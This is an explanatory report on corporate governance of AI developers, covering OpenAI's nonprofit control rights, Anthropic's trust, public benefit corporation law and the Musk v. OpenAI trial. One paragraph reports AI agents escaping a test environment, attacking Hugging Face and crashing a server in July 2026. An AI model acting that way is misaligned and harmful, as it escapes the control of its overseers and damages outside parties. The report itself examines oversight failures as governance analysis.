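| OpenAI Group needs approval to | What the approval protects |
|---|---|
| Amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines | The board's own rules of procedure |
| Amend the charter article that states its mission | The purpose that OpenAI Group shares with the Foundation |
| Agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", typically a merger or takeover, or sell material assets | The business itself, since the Foundation could otherwise end up controlling an empty company |
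| Issue more Class N shares | The Foundation's position as the only holder |
| Create or issue other shares that vote on electing directors | The Foundation's sole power to appoint, though OpenAI Group may issue Class B shares in acquisitions and authorize more of them |
| Change the charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder | The Class N rights, including against changes "by way of merger or otherwise" |

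The last row closes the merger gap in Delaware's class vote. But the list covers the company's structure and very little of what it does. OpenAI Group doesn't need approval under paragraph 7 to sign a huge computing contract, release a model or replace its chief executive. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has separate authority over releases.

Since October 2025, OpenAI Group's bylaws have required a two-thirds vote of its non-employee directors to replace the chief executive, according to trial evidence reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do it. On a board with eight non-employee directors, six would now have to agree instead of five. The Foundation could replace directors who refused, but most of its own directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they might have to vote to remove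 themselves.

This overlap also affects whom the stock protects, because the same shares can protect the public from investors or protect management from both, depending on who votes them. Not For Private Gain argues that if the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the business, the power to choose the board mostly strengthens those directors against big shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defense against a takeover by Elon Musk. Founders often use such rights to entrench themselves.

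The Foundation can also give up these rights. Paragraphs 2 and 7 apply only while it holds Class N stock, and paragraph 2 lets the Foundation's board decide whether to relinquish that stock. If the board relinquished it, the Foundation would lose the power to appoint directors and all six approval rights at once. The memorandum entitles the attorney general to 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or to a charter amendment that weakens the stock, but it doesn't say that the attorney general can veto either. The main protection is the duty that the Foundation's directors owe to the charity. They would have to explain how surrendering control served its mission, and the attorney general could sue if the explanation was unconvincing. If a buyer offered the Foundation $100 billion for its consent, the directors could at least argue that the money would serve the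 mission.

The Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board, as Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. But the sale would make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors, because they would need the votes of about 67% of their own shares, down from about 86%.

These terms are most likely to change at a stock market listing, because new investors and their bankers could refuse to take part unless they do. OpenAI filed its listing papers confidentially in June (Fortune, 2026), so the public had no prospectus to check. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that the Foundation still held the Class N stock and that OpenAI Group had not amended its charter. It asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive a listing. Bracy's coalition asked the Securities and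 Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks before selling shares.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust kept its power over the board when the company listed its shares. The trust elects and removes four directors through a single Class T share, which carries no right to dividends or other payments and generally no vote on ordinary shareholder business. The trust should have five trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health.

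The trust was slow to use its power. Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, and the trust's first choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined the board in May 2024. Its second, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, joined a year later. The trustees also cannot tell Anthropic what to do. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei. They would have to elect directors who then decided, consistently with their own duties, that he should go.

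If Anthropic refused to recognize a director whom the trust had elected, the trustees could go to the Court of Chancery as the holder of the Class T share. It is less clear who could act if the trustees neglected their job. In a 2023 article on the trust, the lawyers John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman wrote that Anthropic could enforce the trust, and so could groups of shareholders that had held a large enough stake for long enough. Unless Anthropic has since changed those terms, the right to hold the trustees to their purpose belongs to the company and investors they are supposed to restrain, and members of the public have no claim.

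The other weakness is that shareholders may be able to change the trust. When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. It gave no figures, so outsiders could not tell how many investors would be needed. The listing then added the founders' controlling Class F share and the Class E shares that carry the employees' limited vote. The Class T share has its own amendment rules, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

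Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and he also doubts that the trustees will use their power for safety. He thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees may choose sensible, experienced directors and still do nothing unusual about AI risk. Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board. That status exempts the company from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

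Anthropic defended the supermajority rule in 2023 by saying that the trust was an experiment and the company might need to correct its mistakes. In its filing, the company gives similar reasons for planning what happens if the Class T stock ever disappears, saying it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The Standard adds that even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired that stock, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. The company also describes the founders in its filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

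This defense has some merit. Outside investors can't outvote the founders, so an impatient fund can't attack the trust through an ordinary shareholder vote. But the founders' share protects the trust only while they support it, and the trustees would most need their power in a dispute with the founders.

The seven founders decide by majority how to vote their share, and if they can't form a majority, the share generally follows the ordinary shareholders' votes. The founders' control can end. Libnanews reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic buys the share back for nothing. The trust would keep its seats, and the ordinary shareholders would elect the rest. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. That could be decades away, and the decisions for which Anthropic created the trust may well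 come much sooner.

### November 2023

OpenAI's board used the strongest power a board has over management, dismissing the chief executive, and lost the dispute that followed. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had complete control of the business. Investors had no board seats, although Microsoft had committed about $13 billion. On 17 November four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving few details.

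After the board removed Altman, some investors considered suing it, according to a Reuters report that Not For Private Gain cites. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Many of them were about to sell shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, also signed the letter. By 22 November, five days after his removal, Altman was chief executive again, and only one of the four, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

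No court ruled that the directors had exceeded their power. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated the episode for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that they had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. But if the staff had left for Microsoft, the directors would have controlled an organization that could no longer build anything. They could still have refused to give way, but that would probably have handed OpenAI's work to a company with no duty to its mission.

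People disagree about whether the board was right, and the staff may have had good reasons for wanting Altman back. The directors won a few concessions, since Altman returned without a board seat and accepted an investigation. Still, anyone who relies on an appointment right should plan for a similar revolt. Directors need a successor who is ready to take over and reasons they can explain to employees on the first day. It also helps if they can take a smaller step, such as delaying a single release, before considering a dismissal. Investors could promise not to hire a developer's staff for six months after a change of chief executive, but few would agree, and the promise would be hard to enforce because California law disfavors such restrictions.

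The same pressure would be stronger today. OpenAI was worth about ten times as much in March 2026 as it was in that share sale, so its employees have more to lose from a crisis. The Foundation can use its Class N stock to replace the board of OpenAI Group, but it can't force employees to work under the new board.

Microsoft, which had learned of Altman's removal only just before the public did, received a non-voting observer seat when he returned. The seat let Microsoft hear about such decisions in advance but not vote on them. Microsoft gave it up in July 2024, less than eight months later, while competition authorities in America and Europe were examining its relationship with OpenAI. It said the new board had made enough progress for the seat to be unnecessary. OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead. Microsoft had far more influence in November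 2023, before it had the seat, because it could offer jobs to all of OpenAI's staff.

An observer seat is more useful to someone who can act on what they hear. Paragraph 10 of the memorandum lets the chair of the Safety and Security Committee attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. The chair also receives everything those directors regularly receive, and any other safety and security information the board sees. He cannot vote at these meetings, but if he hears about a release that worries him, he can take it back to his own committee, which has the authority to halt it.

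## Relying on the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors

Because OpenAI Group and Anthropic are PBCs, a director who wants to delay a dangerous release can appeal to the company's public purpose as well as to the shareholders' long-term interests. But PBC law mostly protects directors who want to be careful, and very few people can use it to compel a director to be careful. An investor may therefore still need a governance condition, even though the directors already have a duty to consider the public.

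### What the statute requires

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The benefit can be almost any good effect, or reduction of a bad effect, on people or interests other than the shareholders. OpenAI Group's charter names the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

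Under section 365(a), the directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. The section doesn't set the weight of each. If a developer can either release a model now and earn an extra $300 million or spend six more weeks testing it, the directors may choose either option, provided they consider all three interests.

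Section 365(b) makes the directors' choice very hard to challenge. They satisfy their duties if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and didn't make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares doesn't count as a conflict unless it would at an ordinary company.

Even directors who fail to balance will rarely have to pay damages. Delaware companies can excuse their directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, and under section 365(c) a failure to balance isn't disloyal if the director had no conflict. A successful plaintiff would therefore usually get only a court order. A charter can change this rule, so an investor could ask for a clause that treats a deliberate failure to balance as disloyalty. Directors would resist it, since they might have to pay damages themselves.

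The public has no claim under these rules. If directors approved a model that helped criminals break into a hospital's computers, the hospital could not sue them for neglecting its interests, because under section 365(b) they owe it no such duty. The hospital might still have a negligence claim against the company.

Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years. The report must state the company's public benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of its success. The board chooses the objectives and standards, so it could choose easy ones and report excellent progress. Delaware law doesn't require the report to be annual or public, although Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* says that it must be both. OpenAI Group has to publish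 an annual report because it agreed to do so in the 2025 memorandum. An investor could ask another PBC to put the same promise in its charter, along with a requirement for outside certification. Section 366 allows both.

### Who can sue, before and after a listing

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 excludes most of them. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares on the day they sue. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% was worth about $17 billion, if every share had the same value. OpenAI raised about $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. At that valuation, 2% is worth $25 billion, and the $11 billion bought less than 1% of the company.

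The Foundation and Microsoft each meet the threshold alone. SoftBank almost certainly does too, because the roughly $41 billion it invested would have been nearly 5% of OpenAI's value in March even without any gains. Smaller investors and employees would have to combine their holdings.

In a listed company, plaintiffs must hold 2% of the shares or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less. For a company the size of OpenAI, a listing would therefore cut the required holding by a factor of more than 8,000. The table uses the March valuation.

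| Who wants to sue OpenAI Group's directors | While it is unlisted | After a listing |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation or Microsoft | Can sue alone | Can sue alone |
| An employee with $10 million of shares | Needs about 1,700 colleagues with as much | Can sue alone |
| A saver with $10,000 of shares | Needs about 1.7 million others | Needs 199 others |
| A member of the public with no shares | Cannot sue | Cannot sue |

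Anthropic has already passed this threshold. At its offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares are worth $2 million, so a well-funded nonprofit could buy enough to sue the company's directors and sell the shares later.

But the nonprofit would have to buy shares before the decision it wanted to challenge. Most claims of this kind are derivative suits, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, and section 327 generally requires the plaintiff to have owned shares at the time of the alleged wrong. The plaintiff must also ask the board to sue first, or show why asking would be pointless. A small shareholder can't avoid the threshold by suing in its own name, either. The Delaware Code's earlier *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019) mentioned only derivative suits, but in 2020 the legislature extended the threshold to every type of action that enforces the balancing duty.

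Making it easier to sue also helps shareholders who care more about profit than safety. A hedge fund with $2 million of Anthropic shares could sue, claiming that the directors had sacrificed too much profit by pausing a training run. Section 365(b) would protect the directors against that claim as well, and this protection is the main reason for a cautious board to value PBC status.

### What courts have said

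No shareholder appears to have won a suit to enforce the balancing duty. Delaware created the PBC in 2013, but its courts gave no direct guidance on it until 29 July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026).

The case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In early 2025 it was about to break a covenant that required it to hold $17 million in cash. Two of its lenders, which also owned about a quarter of its shares, offered to rescue it. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) recounts that the day before the deadline, the lenders raised their offer but asked for the right to convert their debt into shares. Converting at the proposed price of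 $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the company's 2021 funding round, would lift their stake to nearly 85%. They also won the right to appoint a majority of the board. Other shareholders sued the three independent directors who had approved the deal, arguing that the directors should have searched harder for a better one.

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors who sell control must try to get the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because considering only the price would conflict with their duty to balance competing interests. If one buyer offers $100 billion for an AI developer and plans to close its safety team, and another offers $90 billion and will keep the team, the directors may be able to accept the lower bid. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that some lawyers call this defense a "sweet pill". Cook did not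 decide whether courts should examine such a sale more closely than an everyday decision and ask whether the directors' balancing was within a "range of reasonableness".

Cook dismissed the case under section 365(b). The shareholders had conceded that the three directors had no conflict of interest, and they attacked only the search for a better price. Their complaint used the words "public benefit" once, to describe MPower's company type. Cook read the "sound judgment" test as a ban on waste, meaning giving something away for essentially nothing, and MPower had received money it badly needed. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, compare section 365(b) to the business judgment rule, under which courts defer to informed directors who have nothing personal at stake.

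*Drakes Landing* gives little guidance on how a court would treat directors accused of neglecting the public, because nobody properly made that accusation. But Cook wrote that plaintiffs who call directors uninformed must show that they failed to inform themselves about all three interests. Morrison Foerster point out that a director might therefore defeat such a claim by showing that she had considered just one of them. Directors who rushed out a model to make money could show this, since they would certainly have considered stockholders' financial interests. A later court may well reject that reading, because it would make the balancing duty almost impossible to enforce in the cases where the public most needs it.

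A future plaintiff should at least inspect the board's records before suing. Cooley (2026) notes that Cook twice mentioned the shareholders' failure to use section 220, which lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect company records. If the minutes of a meeting about a release showed that the directors discussed revenue for an hour and never mentioned public safety, the plaintiff would have a much better complaint than the one in *Drakes Landing*.

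### How a company stops being a PBC

A PBC can also end its directors' balancing duty by becoming an ordinary company. Delaware used to require a supermajority shareholder vote for this and gave dissenters appraisal rights, which let them make the company buy their shares at a value set by a court. The legislature removed both protections in 2020, so an ordinary charter amendment is now enough unless the charter sets a higher requirement.

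Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, showed that a developer can quietly drop its PBC status. It incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. The Decoder reported at the time that Nevada law would require a yearly outside assessment and a published report. xAI ended its status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that were PBCs, and Musk's lawyer called it one in a court filing against OpenAI. CNBC eventually broke the news after Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, found the filings. xAI had never published an impact report, according to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's findings.

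xAI was subject to Nevada law, so its exit didn't test Delaware's rules. But the record was public the whole time and almost nobody looked. Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, called the PBC "a clear and durable vehicle" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. It is only as durable as the majority that can vote to end it.

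OpenAI Group would find it harder to give up its status as a public benefit corporation, because the Foundation would have to notify the attorney general and then approve the change to the company's mission. Anthropic's founders may hold enough votes to carry a shareholder vote, but the directors elected by the trust could refuse to propose the amendment. An investor in a newer developer could ask for a charter clause that restores the supermajority vote requirement and for a contractual promise of 60 days' notice. The clause should also cover mergers.

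### OpenAI Group's mission-only rule

OpenAI Group's directors have a stricter duty when they deal with safety. In return for not objecting to the recapitalization, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the company's charter to make directors consider only the mission when they decide "safety and security issues". Under paragraph 8 of the memorandum that the California Attorney General signed, they may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". In the example of the six-week delay, directors under the ordinary duty may weigh the lost $300 million against the risk, but OpenAI Group's directors must ignore the shareholders' loss.

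The rule preserves part of an older, broader duty. Not For Private Gain pointed out in 2025 that the operating agreement of OpenAI's previous business put the mission first in everything, and that PBC directors would have no such duty unless the charter created one. The charter now creates that duty for safety and security, while directors apply the ordinary balancing of interests to everything else.

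A shareholder could argue that even this rule is invalid, because under section 365(a) directors "shall" balance, and a charter can't override a mandatory law. *Drakes Landing* gives that argument some support, since Cook rejected an exclusive focus on price as inconsistent with balancing, and an exclusive focus on the mission might seem equally inconsistent. OpenAI Group could reply that Cook set aside a judge-made doctrine, whereas section 141(a) allows a charter to change how a board manages the company. OpenAI Group's argument is probably the better one, and paragraph 8 cites section 141(a), but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

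#### Who could enforce it

The Foundation is in the strongest position to enforce the rule, because it is a large shareholder and can replace directors who break it. But most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be accusing themselves. Microsoft and SoftBank could sue, but they would be asking a court to stop directors from considering the investors' profits. California's attorney general could act on the memorandum. Members of the public could not sue as shareholders, and PBC law gives them no other way to sue.

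A small shareholder, such as an employee worried about safety, could argue that the 2% threshold doesn't apply, because it covers only suits that enforce the balancing duty and the mission-only rule replaces balancing. If a court agreed, the employee could sue without having to assemble $17 billion of shares. The directors would also lose the protection of section 365(b), which covers only decisions that involve balancing. They would still have the business judgment rule, but it doesn't give them discretion to break the charter. OpenAI Group would presumably answer that the mission-only rule just settles how to balance on safety questions, so both the threshold and the protection still apply.

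#### Telling a safety decision from a commercial one

Paragraph 8 expressly applies the rule to everything the members of the Safety and Security Committee decide. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. If OpenAI Group's directors made any decision on those requests, they had to ignore the cost to shareholders.

Outside the committee's work, the boundary between commercial and safety decisions is vague. Releasing a model early to beat a competitor is a commercial decision, but it is also a safety decision if it shortens the testing. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security". A court would probably ask first whether the decision materially changed the risk from a model, and then check the minutes and presentations to see what the directors relied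 on.

The second step is difficult because directors can present a commercial reason as a reason about the mission. They could say that OpenAI needs the $300 million for safety research, or that humanity benefits if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful developers. They may believe this, and they may be right. A judge would have to decide whether the directors had considered the mission or had only used it to justify a decision made for profit. Without an email or a witness showing otherwise, most judges would probably accept the directors' explanation.

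The rule applies to the board, but employees make most safety decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. Not For Private Gain cited the incident when it rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. The record suggests that OpenAI was careless, but nobody has shown that a director took part in these decisions or put profit first. A plaintiff would need to prove that, or prove that the board had failed to oversee the staff.

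An investor who wants a similar rule from another developer could avoid some of these problems by listing the decisions the rule covers. The list might include releasing any model above a stated computing threshold, shortening a planned safety test, restarting a test after a security incident, and any decision that the head of safety objects to in writing. The charter could require staff to refer those decisions to the board and require the directors to record their reasons, so that a court would at least know who decided and what they said at the time.

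## Enforcing a charitable purpose in court

Members of the public can't enforce the duties of a PBC's directors, but an attorney general can enforce the duties of a charity's directors on the public's behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit parent is a charity, so an attorney general could act against its directors even if every investor were happy with them. So far, though, Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, is the person who has taken such a claim against it to trial.

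### How assets become tied to a purpose

Suppose a nonprofit laboratory's articles limit it to research on AI safety, and a donor gives it $10 million to build tests for dangerous AI models. The laboratory must use all its assets for safety research and this gift for the tests. If the directors spend the gift on other safety research, they break the donor's terms. If they spend it on a commercial chatbot, they probably break the articles as well.

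The donor doesn't have to use the word "trust", but must show that they intended to restrict the gift to a charitable purpose. Someone who gives without conditions can't add them years later.

OpenAI's founding articles restrict it to charitable and educational work and rule out "the private gain of any person", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). They define its specific purpose as funding AI research, development and distribution, and add that the technology will benefit the public. A breach is hard to prove because that purpose covers most of what an AI company does. A narrower purpose, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, would be easier to enforce.

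Directors can amend the purpose in a charity's articles, but the new purpose generally governs only assets the charity receives afterward. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California charity had leased out its hospital and wanted to spend much of the rent on clinics for the poor. The court refused to allow this, even though the clinics were also charitable, because the charity held its assets for running a hospital.

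Directors have a lot of freedom within the charity's purpose. They must take reasonable care and must not profit at the charity's expense, but they can decide which projects to fund and can have the charity own a business. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court judged the directors of a charitable foundation by the rules for company directors, which are more forgiving than those for trustees. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so its directors would ask to be judged by the same rules.

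A court can change a charitable purpose under a doctrine called *cy pres*, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Someone must first show that the original purpose has become illegal, impossible or impracticable. The court then chooses a new purpose close to the old one. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), a donor had left money for the campaign against slavery, which the United States had since abolished. A Massachusetts court redirected the money to helping freed slaves.

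A charity can't change its purpose just because it has found a better use for the money. Beryl Buck left oil shares for the benefit of Marin County, a wealthy area near San Francisco, and their value later rose to hundreds of millions of dollars. The foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, where it would have done more good, but a California court refused in 1986.

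By 2017 OpenAI's founders doubted that they could raise enough in donations to build AGI, so OpenAI could have asked a court to find its original plan impracticable. Instead, its lawyers argued at Musk's trial that its mission had never changed (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, 2026). On that view, OpenAI had changed only how it funded the mission and didn't need a court's permission.

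### Who can sue

American states traditionally left enforcement of charitable trust obligations to the attorney general. A charity's beneficiaries may include the whole public, and if every beneficiary could sue, the charity might spend its donations on defending lawsuits.

*Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964) expanded who can sue to enforce a charity's purpose in California. Most of the trustees of a college that trained osteopaths wanted to turn it into an ordinary medical school, and a minority sued to stop the change. The California Supreme Court held that the minority could sue because trustees have a special interest in how their charity uses its assets. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over Musk's case, wrote in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (available on FindLaw) that the *Holt* court had worried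 about harassing lawsuits from the general public, not from trustees, who are few and already responsible for running the charity. The *Holt* court also saw practical problems in relying on the attorney general alone.

Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code now lists who can sue over a breach of charitable trust by a charitable corporation: the attorney general, any director or officer, the corporation itself, a member suing in its name, and people with a contractual or property interest in the assets. Anyone else can ask the attorney general for relator status, which is permission to bring the case on the state's behalf. The relator normally pays the lawyers, and the attorney general keeps control of the case and can end it.

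That list doesn't name donors, and courts have disagreed about whether they can sue. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery, with conditions attached. If UCLA didn't meet them, the money was to go to another California medical school. The donor said that UCLA had taken the money and never appointed anyone qualified, and a California court allowed the donor to sue.

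The donor lost in *Carl J. Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997). The foundation had given money for nursing scholarships, and the university later closed its nursing school. Connecticut's Supreme Court held that the foundation could not sue because it had not reserved a right to enforce the gift's terms. The two cases differed in the gift terms as well as in state law. L.B. had specified in writing what would happen to the money if UCLA failed to meet the conditions, and a donor who does that is much more likely to be allowed to sue in any state.

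The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American law by legal scholars, allows the donor who created a charitable trust (the settlor) to sue to enforce it. Gonzalez Rogers relied on it in Musk's case, but courts in other states don't have to follow it.

Delaware has no list like California's of who may sue over a charitable corporation, and its courts have long treated the attorney general as the proper person to bring suit. Directors of Delaware charities are also in a weaker position than California's. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director of an ordinary company sue on the company's behalf, partly because the shareholders could do so. A charity's director could argue that a charity has no shareholders, but that argument might fail. A Delaware donor without a written right to enforce the gift is probably better off taking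 the evidence to the attorney general than going to court alone.

### Musk v. OpenAI

#### The promise and the money

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He paid $5 million a quarter in the early years and $12.7 million in total for office rent. He had no gift agreement, so his case relied mostly on emails.

In June 2015 Altman described his plans to Musk, including a nonprofit that would own the technology "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." An exchange in September 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit company, was more useful to Musk. He wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman answered the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Greg Brockman, another founder, sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and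 later sat on OpenAI's board.

In his private notes from that November, however, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because it would be a lie if they changed the structure three months later. In another entry he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him", meaning Musk.

Altman's email is a poor substitute for a contract. He expressed enthusiasm for the nonprofit structure but didn't promise to keep it forever or say what would happen to Musk's money if OpenAI changed course. But Altman knew that Musk had made further funding depend on the answer. OpenAI maintained that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had also considered for-profit plans, and in 2017 he suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow".

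#### The rulings before trial

Musk filed the case in federal court in August 2024 and asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company while the case continued. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025. She called it "a toss-up" whether he could show that his gifts had created a charitable trust, and an injunction before trial requires a stronger case than that.

Her reasoning otherwise helped Musk. Ben & Jerry's had failed to show irreparable harm, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted that the public suffers such harm when a nonprofit uses tax-subsidized donations to turn itself into a for-profit company. She also offered Musk a quick trial. But she said his $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets that February undermined his claim to be worried about this harm.

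A separate California statute covers self-dealing, meaning deals in which a charity's own directors have a financial interest. Only the attorney general, the corporation, and its members, directors, officers and relators can sue under it. Musk and Zilis had already left OpenAI, and the attorney general had not answered their request for relator status, so the judge dismissed Musk's self-dealing claim.

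Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk could sue as a donor on the charitable trust claim. Before trial, OpenAI (2025) again challenged his right to sue, arguing that he had not made the cash donations himself. Most of the money had passed through another nonprofit, YC.org, or through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose manager legally owns the money once the donor pays it in. She rejected the challenge in January 2026. Many rich donors give this way, and under OpenAI's argument they would lose the right to enforce their own terms.

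She also found enough evidence for a trial on whether Musk had given the money for a specific charitable purpose. She ruled only that a reasonable jury could find that he had.

#### The trial and the verdict

A few days before the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims, as Mekelburg and Burnson reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (2026). He kept his claims that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped breach the trust. He asked the court to make them return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the recapitalization.

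OpenAI wanted to tell jurors that neither California's nor Delaware's attorney general had objected to the recapitalization. Gonzalez Rogers allowed witnesses to mention the negotiations with the attorneys general but not the outcome (*Pretrial Order No. 2*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She noted that California's memorandum disclaims any effect on other cases. An attorney general's decision not to object therefore doesn't protect a developer from a donor's lawsuit.

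The trial began on 28 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Two law professors testified for OpenAI that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that one of them said it had generated about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit. Both sides' points have some force. The nonprofit is far richer than donations could have made it, but a charity's directors are supposed to pursue its purpose, and wealth helps only if they spend it on that purpose.

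On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Under the verdict form, that finding ended their deliberations, so they never considered whether anyone had broken a charitable trust. The jury was advisory because judges traditionally decide claims of this kind. Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, and dismissed the claims.

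The verdict therefore did not settle whether the emails created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI broke one. The jury also didn't decide the merits of the claim against Microsoft. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, it didn't consider OpenAI's defense that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business. William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, told reporters that the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", but they made no such finding. Nor did they find that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, though Musk wrote that the two had undoubtedly done so and that the only question was when.

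#### The appeal

Musk promised to appeal, but the case is not over in the district court. He and xAI still have competition claims pending against OpenAI and Microsoft, and OpenAI has claims against them. A party normally has to wait for the whole case to finish before appealing. On 19 May Musk asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the charitable claims so that he could appeal at once. By August she had not done so, and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case. On 26 November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. (xAI has taken a different lawsuit against OpenAI, about trade secrets, to the federal appeals court.)

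An appeal would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the timing was a question of fact, as Goldman noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk would do better to argue that the court used the wrong legal test for when his time to sue began to run. Even if he won, the appeals court would probably send the case back for another trial rather than rule on the charity question.

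Musk and OpenAI may also settle first. In July the judge appointed a mediator for the entire case, including any claim without a final judgment. A settlement would let them privately end a dispute about charitable assets, much as an investor and a developer can agree to drop a covenant, but it would not prevent an attorney general from suing.

### Why the starting date decided the case

A private plaintiff had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust. Musk sued on 5 August 2024, so his claim had to have arisen since early August 2021. The cut-off dates for his other two claims were August 2022 and November 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The November date fits the claim against Microsoft, which Musk added to the case in November 2024.

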